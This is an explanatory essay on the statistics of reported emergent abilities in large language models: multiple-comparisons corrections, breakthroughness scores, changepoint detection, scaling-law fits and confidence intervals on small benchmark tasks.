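# How many reported AI capability jumps survive correction for testing hundreds of tasks

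## What a capability jump is and why the number of tasks tested matters

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Researchers usually measure its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the computation used to train it in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. As models grow, they get better at predicting text along a smooth curve that researchers can extrapolate. Scores on particular tests often rise less smoothly, with several small models doing no better than guessing and then a larger one doing far better. A capability jump is a rise in performance larger than the smaller models' trend predicts. Researchers have reported more than a hundred of these jumps, but they found most of them by looking through hundreds of tests, and a search that large will turn up some striking results by chance.

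Most of the tests belong to benchmark suites. The most important suite here is BIG-Bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, though other sources count 210 or 220. A task is one named test in a suite, such as three-digit addition or unscrambling words. An item is a single question within a task, such as 348 + 275. The more items a task has, the more finely it can measure accuracy. BIG-Bench's task on logical arguments has only 32 items, so a model's score on it moves in steps of about three percentage points.

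A model family is a set of models of different sizes built by the same recipe. OpenAI's GPT-3 family has eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM has three. A scaling curve plots a family's performance on one task against size or training compute, so PaLM's curve has three points. Each point is a separate model. Repeating a training run with a different seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices, produces a different model. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the seed can decide whether a scaling curve looks smooth or sudden.

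### Emergent abilities

Abilities that arrive this way are called "emergent". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied the term to any ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On a scaling curve, performance is near random up to some threshold of scale and substantially above random after it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the definition but notes that critics contest the suddenness.

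Arithmetic is the best-known example. One BIG-Bench task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then performance rises at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, shows the same pattern at 68 billion. But the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model still gets most three-digit additions wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier work by Ganguli and colleagues that found 1% accuracy on three-digit addition at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the rise comes after 13 billion parameters, and the curve's shape there is unknown because GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion.

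The other example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, when given one worked example in the prompt. PaLM did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, with roughly five times the training compute. In between, GPT-3's developers had offered the model's architecture or its training objective as possible reasons for the failure, and had suggested trying a different architecture. It turned out that more scale was enough. (GPT-3 had in fact reached about 55% on the development set with several worked examples, but this did not hold up on the test set. Wei and colleagues rightly gave it no weight.)

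Capability jumps matter even to people with no stake in benchmarks. If abilities can appear between one model size and the next, testing today's model is a poor guide to what its successor will be able to do, and some of the new abilities could be dangerous. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, are sceptical of many reported jumps, but they describe the worry that larger models might acquire "undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities" without warning. Wei and colleagues list inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content among the possible future risks. If most jumps come from noise or coarse measurement, developers can forecast a good deal by measuring small models more carefully, and giving up on forecasting would be a mistake. If even a few dozen are real, a flat curve on a test of some dangerous skill is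 weak evidence that the next model will lack it.

### The list of 137

After the 2022 paper, its lead author, Wei, compiled the known cases in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*: 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 of the 57 topics in MMLU (a suite of multiple-choice exams), seven tasks from individual papers, and twelve prompting or training methods that help only models above a certain size, such as having the model write out its reasoning step by step. BIG-Bench and MMLU therefore supply 118 of the 137.

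For BIG-Bench, Wei and colleagues sorted all 210 tasks by hand. Going by their published lists, 67 were emergent, 58 improved smoothly, 45 were flat (no model beat chance) and 40 fitted none of these categories. They acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgement and that any rule they chose would have involved the same judgement, so two co-authors went through the tasks together and agreed on every one they labelled emergent. Because they worked together, there is no way to tell how often independent readers of the same curves would have disagreed.

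The tasks on the list were chosen without a significance test or a stated minimum number of items. Three tasks were set aside for having too few examples, but the logical arguments task, with 32 items, was kept with a warning that the small number may add noise. The list also includes figure-of-speech detection. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) revisited the BIG-Bench examples but left that task out because its test set was too small and its variance too high.

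Wei and colleagues published all their labels, and a few look odd. They labeled Periodic elements, a task about the chemical elements, as smoothly improving, but Berti and colleagues report that BIG-Bench's developers had identified it as a case of sudden improvement. TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, is on the list of 137 because of a jump in Gopher, another DeepMind model family, so a jump in one family was evidently enough for inclusion. GPT-3 models never beat chance on that test, and the BIG-Bench labels put "truthful qa" among the tasks where performance has no relation to scale.

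The MMLU entries raise a similar doubt. Wei credits the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with seven topics, but Wei and colleagues report that the same model scores around 25%, the level of random guessing, in all four of MMLU's subject groups. Both can be true, since a model can know some anatomy and little else. But when a model is guessing on average and its best topics are picked out of 57, some of them will have scored well by luck.

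Most of these jumps also come at the last point on a model family's curve. Of the 118 suite tasks, Wei credits 92 to the largest model in a family: 44 to Chinchilla 70B, 25 to PaLM 540B, 15 to GPT-3 175B and 8 to LaMDA 137B. No larger model in those families exists to confirm the rise.

### What luck alone produces

Suppose the larger model gets 13 items right on a task with 32 items, each offering four answers. A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. Here, it is that the model is guessing, with a 25% chance of being right on each item. A model that guesses would get 8 items right on average.

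The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. For 13 or more correct answers out of 32, it is 0.038. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant, so the larger model's score counts as better than chance. If the model was guessing, that conclusion is a false positive.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A model with a true accuracy of 40% has a modest but real ability, yet it would reach the 13 right answers needed for significance only about 54% of the time. With 320 items instead of 32, a test at the same 0.05 threshold would almost always detect that ability.

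Suppose a model guesses on 210 tasks like this one. It would be expected to get 13 or more correct answers on about eight of them (210 × 0.038). If the smaller models are guessing too, most of those eight scaling curves will look like emergence, staying flat near 25% and then rising to 40% or more at the end. Someone who sees only these eight curves cannot tell that they are due to chance. A correction therefore has to count the whole family of tests, meaning all the comparisons that somebody made or could have reported, including the dull ones. Standard statistical methods require stronger evidence as that number grows. Some limit the chance of even one false positive, while others limit the share of false positives among the findings (the false discovery rate).

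Subtracting eight from 67 does not show that the remaining 59 jumps are real. Tasks differ widely in their number of items, and a task with thousands of items will hardly ever reach 40% by luck. A more serious problem is that a false positive rate depends on a threshold, and the hand labels had none. Two people judged whether each curve ended "substantially" above random, a standard that may have been stricter or laxer than p < 0.05 and probably varied between tasks. They also looked at several model families at once. Testing GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM on 210 tasks can produce up to 630 curves, and each one is another chance for a false positive.

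### The multiple-comparisons objection and its arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues raised this problem briefly near the end of their paper, which mostly argues that scoring rules and small test sets create the appearance of jumps. They wrote that claims of emergent abilities are possibly "infected by a failure to control for multiple comparisons". BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics (scoring rules) per task and about 10 model families, which they put at roughly a million combinations of task, metric and family. With so many combinations, some would be likely to show a jump by chance.

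The multiplication is wrong, since 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000, less than a tenth of a million. The error appears in both the May 2023 preprint and the conference version.

Even 88,000 is too high, because it assumes 40 metrics per task. The same paper lists 39 preferred metrics across all of BIG-Bench, and several of them measure gender bias, so they don't apply to tasks like addition. If a typical task has between one and three usable metrics, the total falls to between 2,200 and 6,600. These chances are also far from independent, because different metrics applied to one task grade the same answers.

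Does the objection survive the smaller count? I think it plainly does.

At a threshold of 0.05, even 2,200 comparisons among models that are only guessing would give about 110 false positives, while 88,000 would give about 4,400. The miscount affects how severe a correction should be. Schaeffer and colleagues did not apply one, and they state explicitly that nothing in their paper shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

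As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a multiple-comparisons correction for the full list of 137 reported jumps. Berti and colleagues review the main reanalyses of emergence and describe none that makes this correction. Most of the 137 also remain untested against Berti and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires an identified mechanism inside the model.

*Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024) comes closest to a formal test. It groups 1,186 models by size and compares the groups' scores on six benchmarks, using analysis of variance followed by Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of pairs compared within a benchmark. Many of the differences between size groups were not significant, and the paper treats its results as a challenge to emergence. This is weak evidence about the 137 abilities on Wei's list.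 The pool mixes 31 architectures, and 63% of the models are fine-tuned versions, so the pooled scores could easily hide a jump within one model family. MMLU is one of the six benchmarks, but the paper uses a single MMLU score and does not separately test each of the 51 MMLU topics on Wei's list.

Limited access to the models is a more likely obstacle to correcting for multiple tests than unfamiliarity with the method. *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* (2023) applied two standard corrections in a study that used part of BIG-Bench, and found no significant correlation between performance and similarity to the training data. Calculating a rough p-value against chance takes only a score and the number of items, but checking whether a rise is really a jump, or whether it would happen again, takes the models' answers or new training runs. When Schaeffer and colleagues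 did their analysis, outsiders could not query the PaLM or Chinchilla model families, which account for 93 of the 118 suite tasks on the list.

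## How a jump is detected and what each test can show

The list of 137 came from people judging by eye which scaling curves rose suddenly. BIG-Bench's developers had also proposed two scores calculated from a curve. Breakthroughness is high when one step makes up most of the rise, and linearity is high when performance climbs steadily. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives both formulas. Schaeffer and colleagues use only breakthroughness, which they call the "emergence score".

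Take n models ordered from smallest to largest, with performances $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Let I be the highest performance minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the best model is smaller than the worst one. Then

$$\text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median of } (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

The formulas differ only in whether they use the mean or the median of the squared steps. One very large step raises the mean a lot but hardly changes the median.

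Suppose five models have accuracies of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.30. The range is 0.28, and the squared differences between consecutive models are 0, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0784. Their median is 0.0001, which has a square root of 0.01, so breakthroughness is 0.28/0.01 = 28. Their mean is about 0.0197, which has a square root of about 0.14, so linearity is about 0.28/0.14 = 2. If the five models improved in four equal steps instead, both measures would be 4.

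| Five models, smallest to largest | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.30 | 28 | 2.0 |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.31 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 9, 12 correct out of 32 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 12 correct out of 32 | undefined (division by zero) | 2.0 |

### Where the breakthroughness score goes wrong

The last two rows of the table show curves from a small test of 32 four-choice items. A model that guesses gets 12 or more right about 8% of the time, so neither curve is strong evidence of anything. The first curve still has a breakthroughness of 5.7, above the 4 of a steady climb. That score would fall to 2.8 if the fourth model had answered one more item correctly, and it would have no finite value if the model had answered one fewer, because the median step would be zero.

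Tests with few items produce many ties between neighbouring models, which shrink the denominator. Longer tests don't always help, because several small models may all score zero on a task that demands an exact answer. The formula then doesn't work for the most striking curves.

The formulas also ignore the distance between model sizes. Suppose the models in the third row have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 128 billion parameters. Accuracy then rises steadily, by three percentage points with every doubling. But the last step covers four doublings, so it is four times as large as the others, and breakthroughness is 7. The GPT-3 family has a similar gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

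The problem is worse for PaLM, because its curve has only three points and therefore two steps. The median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so breakthroughness and linearity are always equal. On PaLM alone, a perfectly even climb gets a higher breakthroughness score (2) than a curve with one sudden step (1.4).

Neither score comes with a null distribution, which shows how often each value occurs when there is no jump, but simulation can supply one. For the 32-item task, a computer would draw five random results for models that guess, calculate the score, and repeat this perhaps 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated curves that score at least as high as the real one. The analyst has to choose a rule for zero denominators beforehand and apply it to both real and simulated curves.

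Schaeffer and colleagues did not run such a simulation. They wrote that the score "only suggests emergence" and checked their results against the hand labels, which have no null distribution either. To run a simulation, they would have had to choose how the models perform when there is no jump. The models could all be guessing, or they could be improving smoothly, and a score that is rare in one case may be common in the other.

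### Four null hypotheses

At least four null hypotheses are possible, and rejecting each one shows something different:

1. Chance: the largest model is guessing.
2. No gain: the largest model is no better than the next smaller one.
3. Smooth curve: the largest model's gain fits a smooth curve through the smaller models.
4. Retraining: the gain would not recur in a new training run.

Rejecting the hypothesis that the largest model performs at chance shows that it has some ability. Models also have some ability on tasks where performance improves smoothly, so a low p-value against chance is not evidence of a jump.

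Rejecting "no gain" shows that the larger model is better than its neighbour. For 9 and 12 correct answers out of 32, a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the test does not show even that. But steady improvement without a jump can easily lead to rejecting "no gain". If the models in the third row of the table had each answered 1,000 items, the rise from 0.19 to 0.31 would be about six standard errors, although accuracy grew at the same rate per doubling throughout.

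A jump is a rise larger than the smaller models' trend predicts, so only rejecting the smooth-curve hypothesis supports calling a rise a jump. To test this hypothesis, an analyst fits a curve to the smaller models' scores, extends it to the largest model's size, and checks whether that model's observed score falls outside the margin of error. The margin has to cover both the uncertainty of the fitted curve and the binomial error of the largest model's score.

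The retraining hypothesis is about the training recipe, not the particular trained models that the other tests examine. Adding test items can't test it, because they only measure the same models more precisely. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small models on a counting task from 250 seeds and used the two scores to pick out the most abrupt and the most linear scaling curves. Both kinds came from the same data and training settings.

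Rejecting the retraining hypothesis therefore takes several runs at each size. With three runs at each of two sizes, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so a test that shuffles the size labels can't give a p-value below 1/20, even if every large model beats every small one. With one run at each size, as is usual for large language models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/2.

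Recurrence in a new run can't establish a jump by itself, because a steady improvement would also recur. Claiming that scale caused a jump requires rejecting both the smooth-curve and the retraining hypotheses.

### Which curves count as smooth

The smooth-curve test depends heavily on which curves the analyst allows. The usual scaling law is a power law, $y = a + bx^{-c_0}$, where y is an error rate or loss, x is model size or compute, and a is the level that error approaches but never passes. Under a power law, error falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly, so it cannot stay flat and then drop.

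A test that allows only power laws as smooth curves is too strict, because any task that starts at chance and later improves will look like a jump, however gradual the improvement. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes scaling data as often containing curves that start flat and then gradually begin to follow a power law.

A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, can do this. It runs along a floor, rises, and levels off below a ceiling. But it is too flexible. For example, a sigmoid with a floor of 0.02 and a ceiling of 1 can be steep enough to pass through 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.027 and 0.30 at five evenly spaced sizes. On a 100-item test, nobody could distinguish it from the first curve in the table. The smaller models all score near the floor, so their scores give almost no information about where the rise begins or how steep it is. A sigmoid fitted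 to them can fit nearly any score for the largest model, so the smooth-curve hypothesis becomes almost impossible to reject.

### Broken scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible curve made of several power laws joined at "breaks". With one break, the formula is

$$y = a + bx^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

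On logarithmic axes, and after subtracting $a$, this is close to two straight lines with a bend between them. The constant $c_0$ sets the slope of the first line, and $c_1$ sets the change in slope at the break. The break lies at $x = d_1$, and a smaller $f_1$ makes the bend tighter. Each further break adds three constants.

The formula extrapolates well when there is enough data. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared its predictions for the rest with those of four simpler formulas. The formula was the most accurate on 15 of 20 language curves, including 7 of the 10 from BIG-Bench. However, those BIG-Bench curves track a single 262-million-parameter model as its training data grows, so they provide little evidence about jumps between model sizes.

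A break is also a much weaker criterion than a jump. The paper counts any curve with at least one break as "emergent", which includes practically every curve it plots. A break can be a change of slope too gentle to notice by eye, and it resembles a reported jump only when the slope changes a lot over a short distance. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is not evidence that the breaks are real.

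In the paper's most relevant experiment, the researchers trained small models on four-digit addition, using datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 seeds at each size. The fitted curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples. To predict the rest of the curve accurately, they needed some runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415, very close to the break. So a smooth formula can describe a sudden rise but fail to forecast it from smaller models.

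### Why five or six model sizes are too few

With one break, the formula has six unknown constants: a, b, $c_0$, $c_1$, $d_1$ and $f_1$. Five model sizes can't determine them, since many different curves will fit equally well. Six sizes generally allow an exact fit, which leaves no data to test the formula against.

Knowing that the smaller models are guessing helps a little, because the first slope is then zero and the level of chance fixes b once a is known, which leaves four constants to estimate. But when only the largest model is above chance, its one score isn't enough to determine where the break is, how sharp it is and how steep the curve is afterwards.

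Caballero and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores of the seven smaller GPT-3 models and accurately predicted the score of the eighth, with 175 billion parameters, on some tasks. On many others, they report, training runs vary so much that an accurate prediction would take considerably more than seven model sizes. They also found that this variation is generally larger when scores are plotted against model size than against, for example, the amount of training data.

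Their method for choosing the number of breaks also has a problem here. It sets aside the largest few models, fits curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeps the number whose curve best predicts the performance of the models left out. For 92 of the 118 suite tasks on Wei's list, the reported jump is at the largest model in the family, so setting that model aside removes the jump, and the remaining points give no reason to include a break.

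### Searching for changepoints

Changepoint detection doesn't need a formula for the whole curve. It looks for places where an ordered series changes level. A common algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), divides the series into segments and, in the version written out in *Self-Supervised Evolutionary Learning of Neurodynamic Progression and Identity Manifolds from EEG* (2026), minimises

$$\sum_{\text{segments}}\ \sum_{\text{points}} (y - \text{segment mean})^2 + \beta m$$

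where m is the number of breaks and β is a penalty for each one. Without the penalty, the best solution would put every point in its own segment. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of short ecological series, uses the standard penalty $\beta = 2\sigma^2 \ln n$, where σ is the size of the noise and n the number of points.

For the accuracies 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.30, the sum of squares without a break is 0.062. A break before the last model reduces it to less than 0.0001. If the noise is about 0.01, the penalty is 0.0003, which is much smaller than this reduction, so PELT adds the break.

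In this form, PELT would also accept breaks in a steady climb. Given accuracies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on a 1,000-item test, it puts a break at every step, because each segment has to be level. A break is therefore evidence against the "no gain" hypothesis but not against a smooth curve. One remedy is to subtract the trend first. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) did this and also required at least three points in every segment. That requirement is sensible, since a single point always matches its own mean, but it prevents the method from finding any break in a curve with five model sizes.

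The penalty matters because some other methods return as many breaks as the user requests. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the mix of topics in Reddit discussions month by month. PELT found no break at any penalty tried, while two methods that fix the number of breaks in advance returned every number requested, from one to five. The paper concludes that the topics drifted gradually. But *How Short Is Too Short?* found that in short series, searches using a common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, rarely report too many breaks but often report too few, and it warns against reading "no changepoints" as "no change".

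Davis and Walther (2026), in *An Optimal False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedure for Changepoint Detection*, give a formula that shows why the last point on a curve is such a bad place for a jump. The ease of detecting a change depends on its "energy",

$$\text{energy} = |\text{change in level}| \times \sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}}$$

where the change is measured in units of noise, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of points before and after it, up to the next changepoint or the end of the series. With four models before the jump and one after, the multiplier is 0.89. Adding any number of smaller models can never raise it above 1, but adding one larger model that keeps the new level raises it to 1.15. To confirm a jump at the end of a curve, training the next size up is worth more than filling in the bottom.

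The harder problem is deciding what to count as noise in that formula. If the noise includes only the error from using a finite number of test items, a rise of 0.28 is very large by comparison. But if separate training runs differ by about 0.15, the same rise is less than twice the noise. A scaling curve with one training run per model size can't show which case applies.

Detecting a jump is easier within a single training run, because researchers can save and test the model at many steps. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) lists three ways to locate a sudden change in the resulting curve: the steepest slope, the first crossing of a threshold, and the first bend in a fit made of three straight lines. All three assume that a sudden change took place and only estimate where.

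### A combined test on 49 chat models

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models from eight families on emotional-support conversations, using nine measures of behaviour. They set an unusually strict standard for "strong emergence", which requires a broken scaling law, PELT and a search for the bend in a flexible curve to all detect the change at p < 0.01. They also corrected their comparisons between neighbouring models for multiple testing.

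Requiring three methods to agree should reduce false positives, but not as much as three separate experiments would, because all three methods use the same scores. This requirement also makes real jumps very hard to confirm. The release sequences in the study include two Kimi models, four GLM models, five Claude Opus models and seven from OpenAI. A one-break curve has six constants, so only the OpenAI sequence has more points than the curve has constants. Failing to find strong emergence in sequences this short would be weak evidence against jumps.

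The clearest sudden change in the paper is a drop in the score for holding back unwanted advice, which fell by 2.44 points on a 1-to-10 scale between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The average over all nine measures fell by only 0.32. The researchers had not named this measure as their target in advance, so they checked the drop against a permutation test covering every combination of measure and model transition, and got p < 0.005. This result rejects the hypothesis of no change after accounting for the search, which the hand labels on BIG-Bench did not account for. The test cannot address the retraining hypothesis, because the study had only one GPT-5.

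## Scoring rules and small test sets

Changepoint tests and fitted curves take a model's scores as given. But each score also depends on the scoring rule, which turns the model's answers into a number, and on how many items the task has. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the choice of scoring rule and a small number of items can each make steady improvement look like a jump.

### How exact match hides steady progress

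Language models read and write text in tokens, short pieces such as a word or a digit. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A loss of 0.7 means a probability of exp(−0.7), or about 50%.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law as the number of parameters N grows:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

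Here c is the model size at which the loss equals 1, and α is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls. Reversing the logarithm gives the per-token accuracy:

$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

Exact match, a common scoring rule for arithmetic, gives a point only if every token of the answer is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

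$$\text{exact match}(N) \approx p(N)^L = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

(The paper's appendix takes a longer route to this formula, including a step that they admit "would make most mathematicians cry". Independence gives it in one line.)

The table shows this calculation for a five-token answer, with c = 1.12 billion and α = −0.5 chosen only for illustration.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Exact match on 5 tokens | Average wrong tokens out of 5 |
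|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.06 | 35% | 0.5% | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.33 | 72% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.11 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The first tenfold increase in model size removes 1.8 wrong tokens per answer, and the second removes 0.9. The second seems to help more under exact match, however, because it raises accuracy by 40 percentage points, compared with 18 for the first. A model with 100 million parameters would get fewer than one answer in ten million right, so the exact-match curve looks flat before it rises.

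Under these assumptions, the rise is still predictable. Taking logarithms twice turns the last formula into a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln(\text{exact match})) = \ln L + \alpha \ln\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)$$

An analyst who knew the first two exact-match scores, 0.5% and 19%, could extend this line and predict about 59% for the largest model.

Some of these assumptions are doubtful. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent. If a model's errors tend to fall in the same answers, for example because it fails to carry a digit, more answers will be entirely right than the formula predicts. The power law is a bigger assumption. Researchers have established it for the average loss over large collections of text, but the derivation needs it to hold for the loss on the answers to one particular task. Du, Zeng and colleagues point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities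 of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that these two losses are not the same. If the loss on additions fell suddenly at some model size, a jump in exact match would reflect a real change in the rate of improvement.

### What a score of zero means

Predicting a jump in accuracy from smaller models requires measuring their accuracy, and a task with n items can only measure accuracy in steps of 1/n. A model that is right 0.5% of the time will score zero about 61% of the time on 100 items (0.995 to the power 100) and less than 1% of the time on 1,000 items. A task needs about 600 items to have a 95% chance of recording at least one right answer from this model.

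The straight-line method also can't use a score of zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On a 100-item test, the three models in the table would most likely score about 0%, 19% and 59%, so the smallest would seem to lack the ability altogether.

An error bar shows how much a score could have differed by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of an observed accuracy $\hat{p}$ is

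$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Miller relies on the central limit theorem, which makes the average of many independent results follow a bell curve.

On small tests, this interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with known accuracies between 0 and 1 and checked how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time on average, and they did much worse when the true accuracy was near 0 or 1. If a model gets every item wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model can never succeed.

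An exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. It contains every value of the true accuracy that gives at least a 2.5% chance of scoring as high as the observed score or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of scoring as low or lower.

| Score | Bell-curve interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 0 of 250 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
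| 10 of 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 10.0% to 33.7% |
| 50 of 250 | 15.0% to 25.0% | 15.2% to 25.5% |

The two methods roughly agree for a score of 20% but not for a score of zero, and most of the points on a reported jump are zeros when the scoring rule is exact match. Three models that each score zero on 50 items could have true accuracies of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, a steep improvement that their scores don't show. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. For zero out of 50, the Wilson interval has the same upper limit as the exact interval, 7.1%.

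BIG-Bench and MMLU are large, but Bowyer and colleagues say that analysts should treat each sub-task separately. MMLU has 14,042 test questions across 57 topics, an average of 246 per topic. On a topic that size, the score of a model that guesses at random has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so the model would score 30% or more on about two of the 57 topics.

### Comparing two models on the same items

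A claim about a jump concerns the difference between two models. If both answered the same items, an analyst can compare them item by item, and the difficulty of the items partly cancels out. The variance of the difference (the square of its standard error) is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}_A-\hat{p}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A)+\text{Var}(s_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores on a single item. The covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same items easy.

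Suppose a small model gets 10 of 50 items right and a larger one gets 18. Treating these as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.07. If the larger model solved nine of the ten items that the smaller one did, plus nine new ones, then it was right on nine of the ten items where the models disagree. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time, as it would in ten tosses of a fair coin. Comparing the models item by item therefore lowers the p-value from about 0.07 to about 0.02.

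When two models' scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller mistakenly gives the reduction as one third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference falls to 1/12, a reduction of one half. Miller then uses 1/9 to estimate that a test needs 969 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The corrected figure is 727.

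Detecting a large jump takes far fewer items. For a rise from 25% to 45%, with the same power and no benefit from pairing, Miller's formula gives about 85 items, still far more than the 32 in BIG-Bench's logical arguments task.

Pairing helps least with the curves that people call emergent. If the smaller model gets everything wrong, its score never varies and the covariance is zero. If it guesses at random, its correct answers are unrelated to which items the larger model gets right. Pairing also requires both models' answers to individual items, and for most of the jumps on Wei's list, outsiders had only the totals.

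Miller also suggests recording the probability that a model gives to the right answer when it answers without writing out its reasoning. In one example with evenly spread item difficulty, this removes two thirds of the variance in a single model's average score. It also replaces a right-or-wrong mark with a continuous score, as Schaeffer and colleagues did to test their explanation.

### Retesting GPT-3's arithmetic

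Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's interface in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers had four or five digits, performance under exact match rose suddenly with model size.

They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size. The models had not changed, so the suddenness in the first plot depended on the scoring rule.

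This shows that the models' answers were getting closer to the right ones, but not necessarily that their arithmetic was improving. A model could reduce its edit distance by learning how many digits a sum should have, or by estimating the first digit, without learning to add. With only four model sizes, including a 26-fold gap between the two largest, many curves would look smooth.

Their second test kept exact match but added more items. Even the smallest model then scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the $p^L$ formula predicts. I find this more convincing than changing the scoring rule, because it doesn't depend on how much credit a half-right answer deserves. The smaller models had a weak ability that the original tests had too few items to detect, so these two cases do not meet the 2022 definition of emergence.

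Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for getting several images in a row right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps reported in language models arose that way.

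### What the 92% figure counts

To find out how widespread the problem was, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the breakthroughness score for combinations of task, metric and model family in published BIG-Bench results. They found possible emergence under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In the hand-labelled data, emergence appeared under four metrics, and two of them, exact string match and multiple choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option.

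The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common those two metrics are. If the two metrics also made up 92% of all the combinations the labellers could have marked as emergent, we would expect the same figure even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues do not make this comparison. The absence of emergence on 34 or more metrics is also weak evidence, because a metric that BIG-Bench uses for only one or two tasks has few chances to show a jump.

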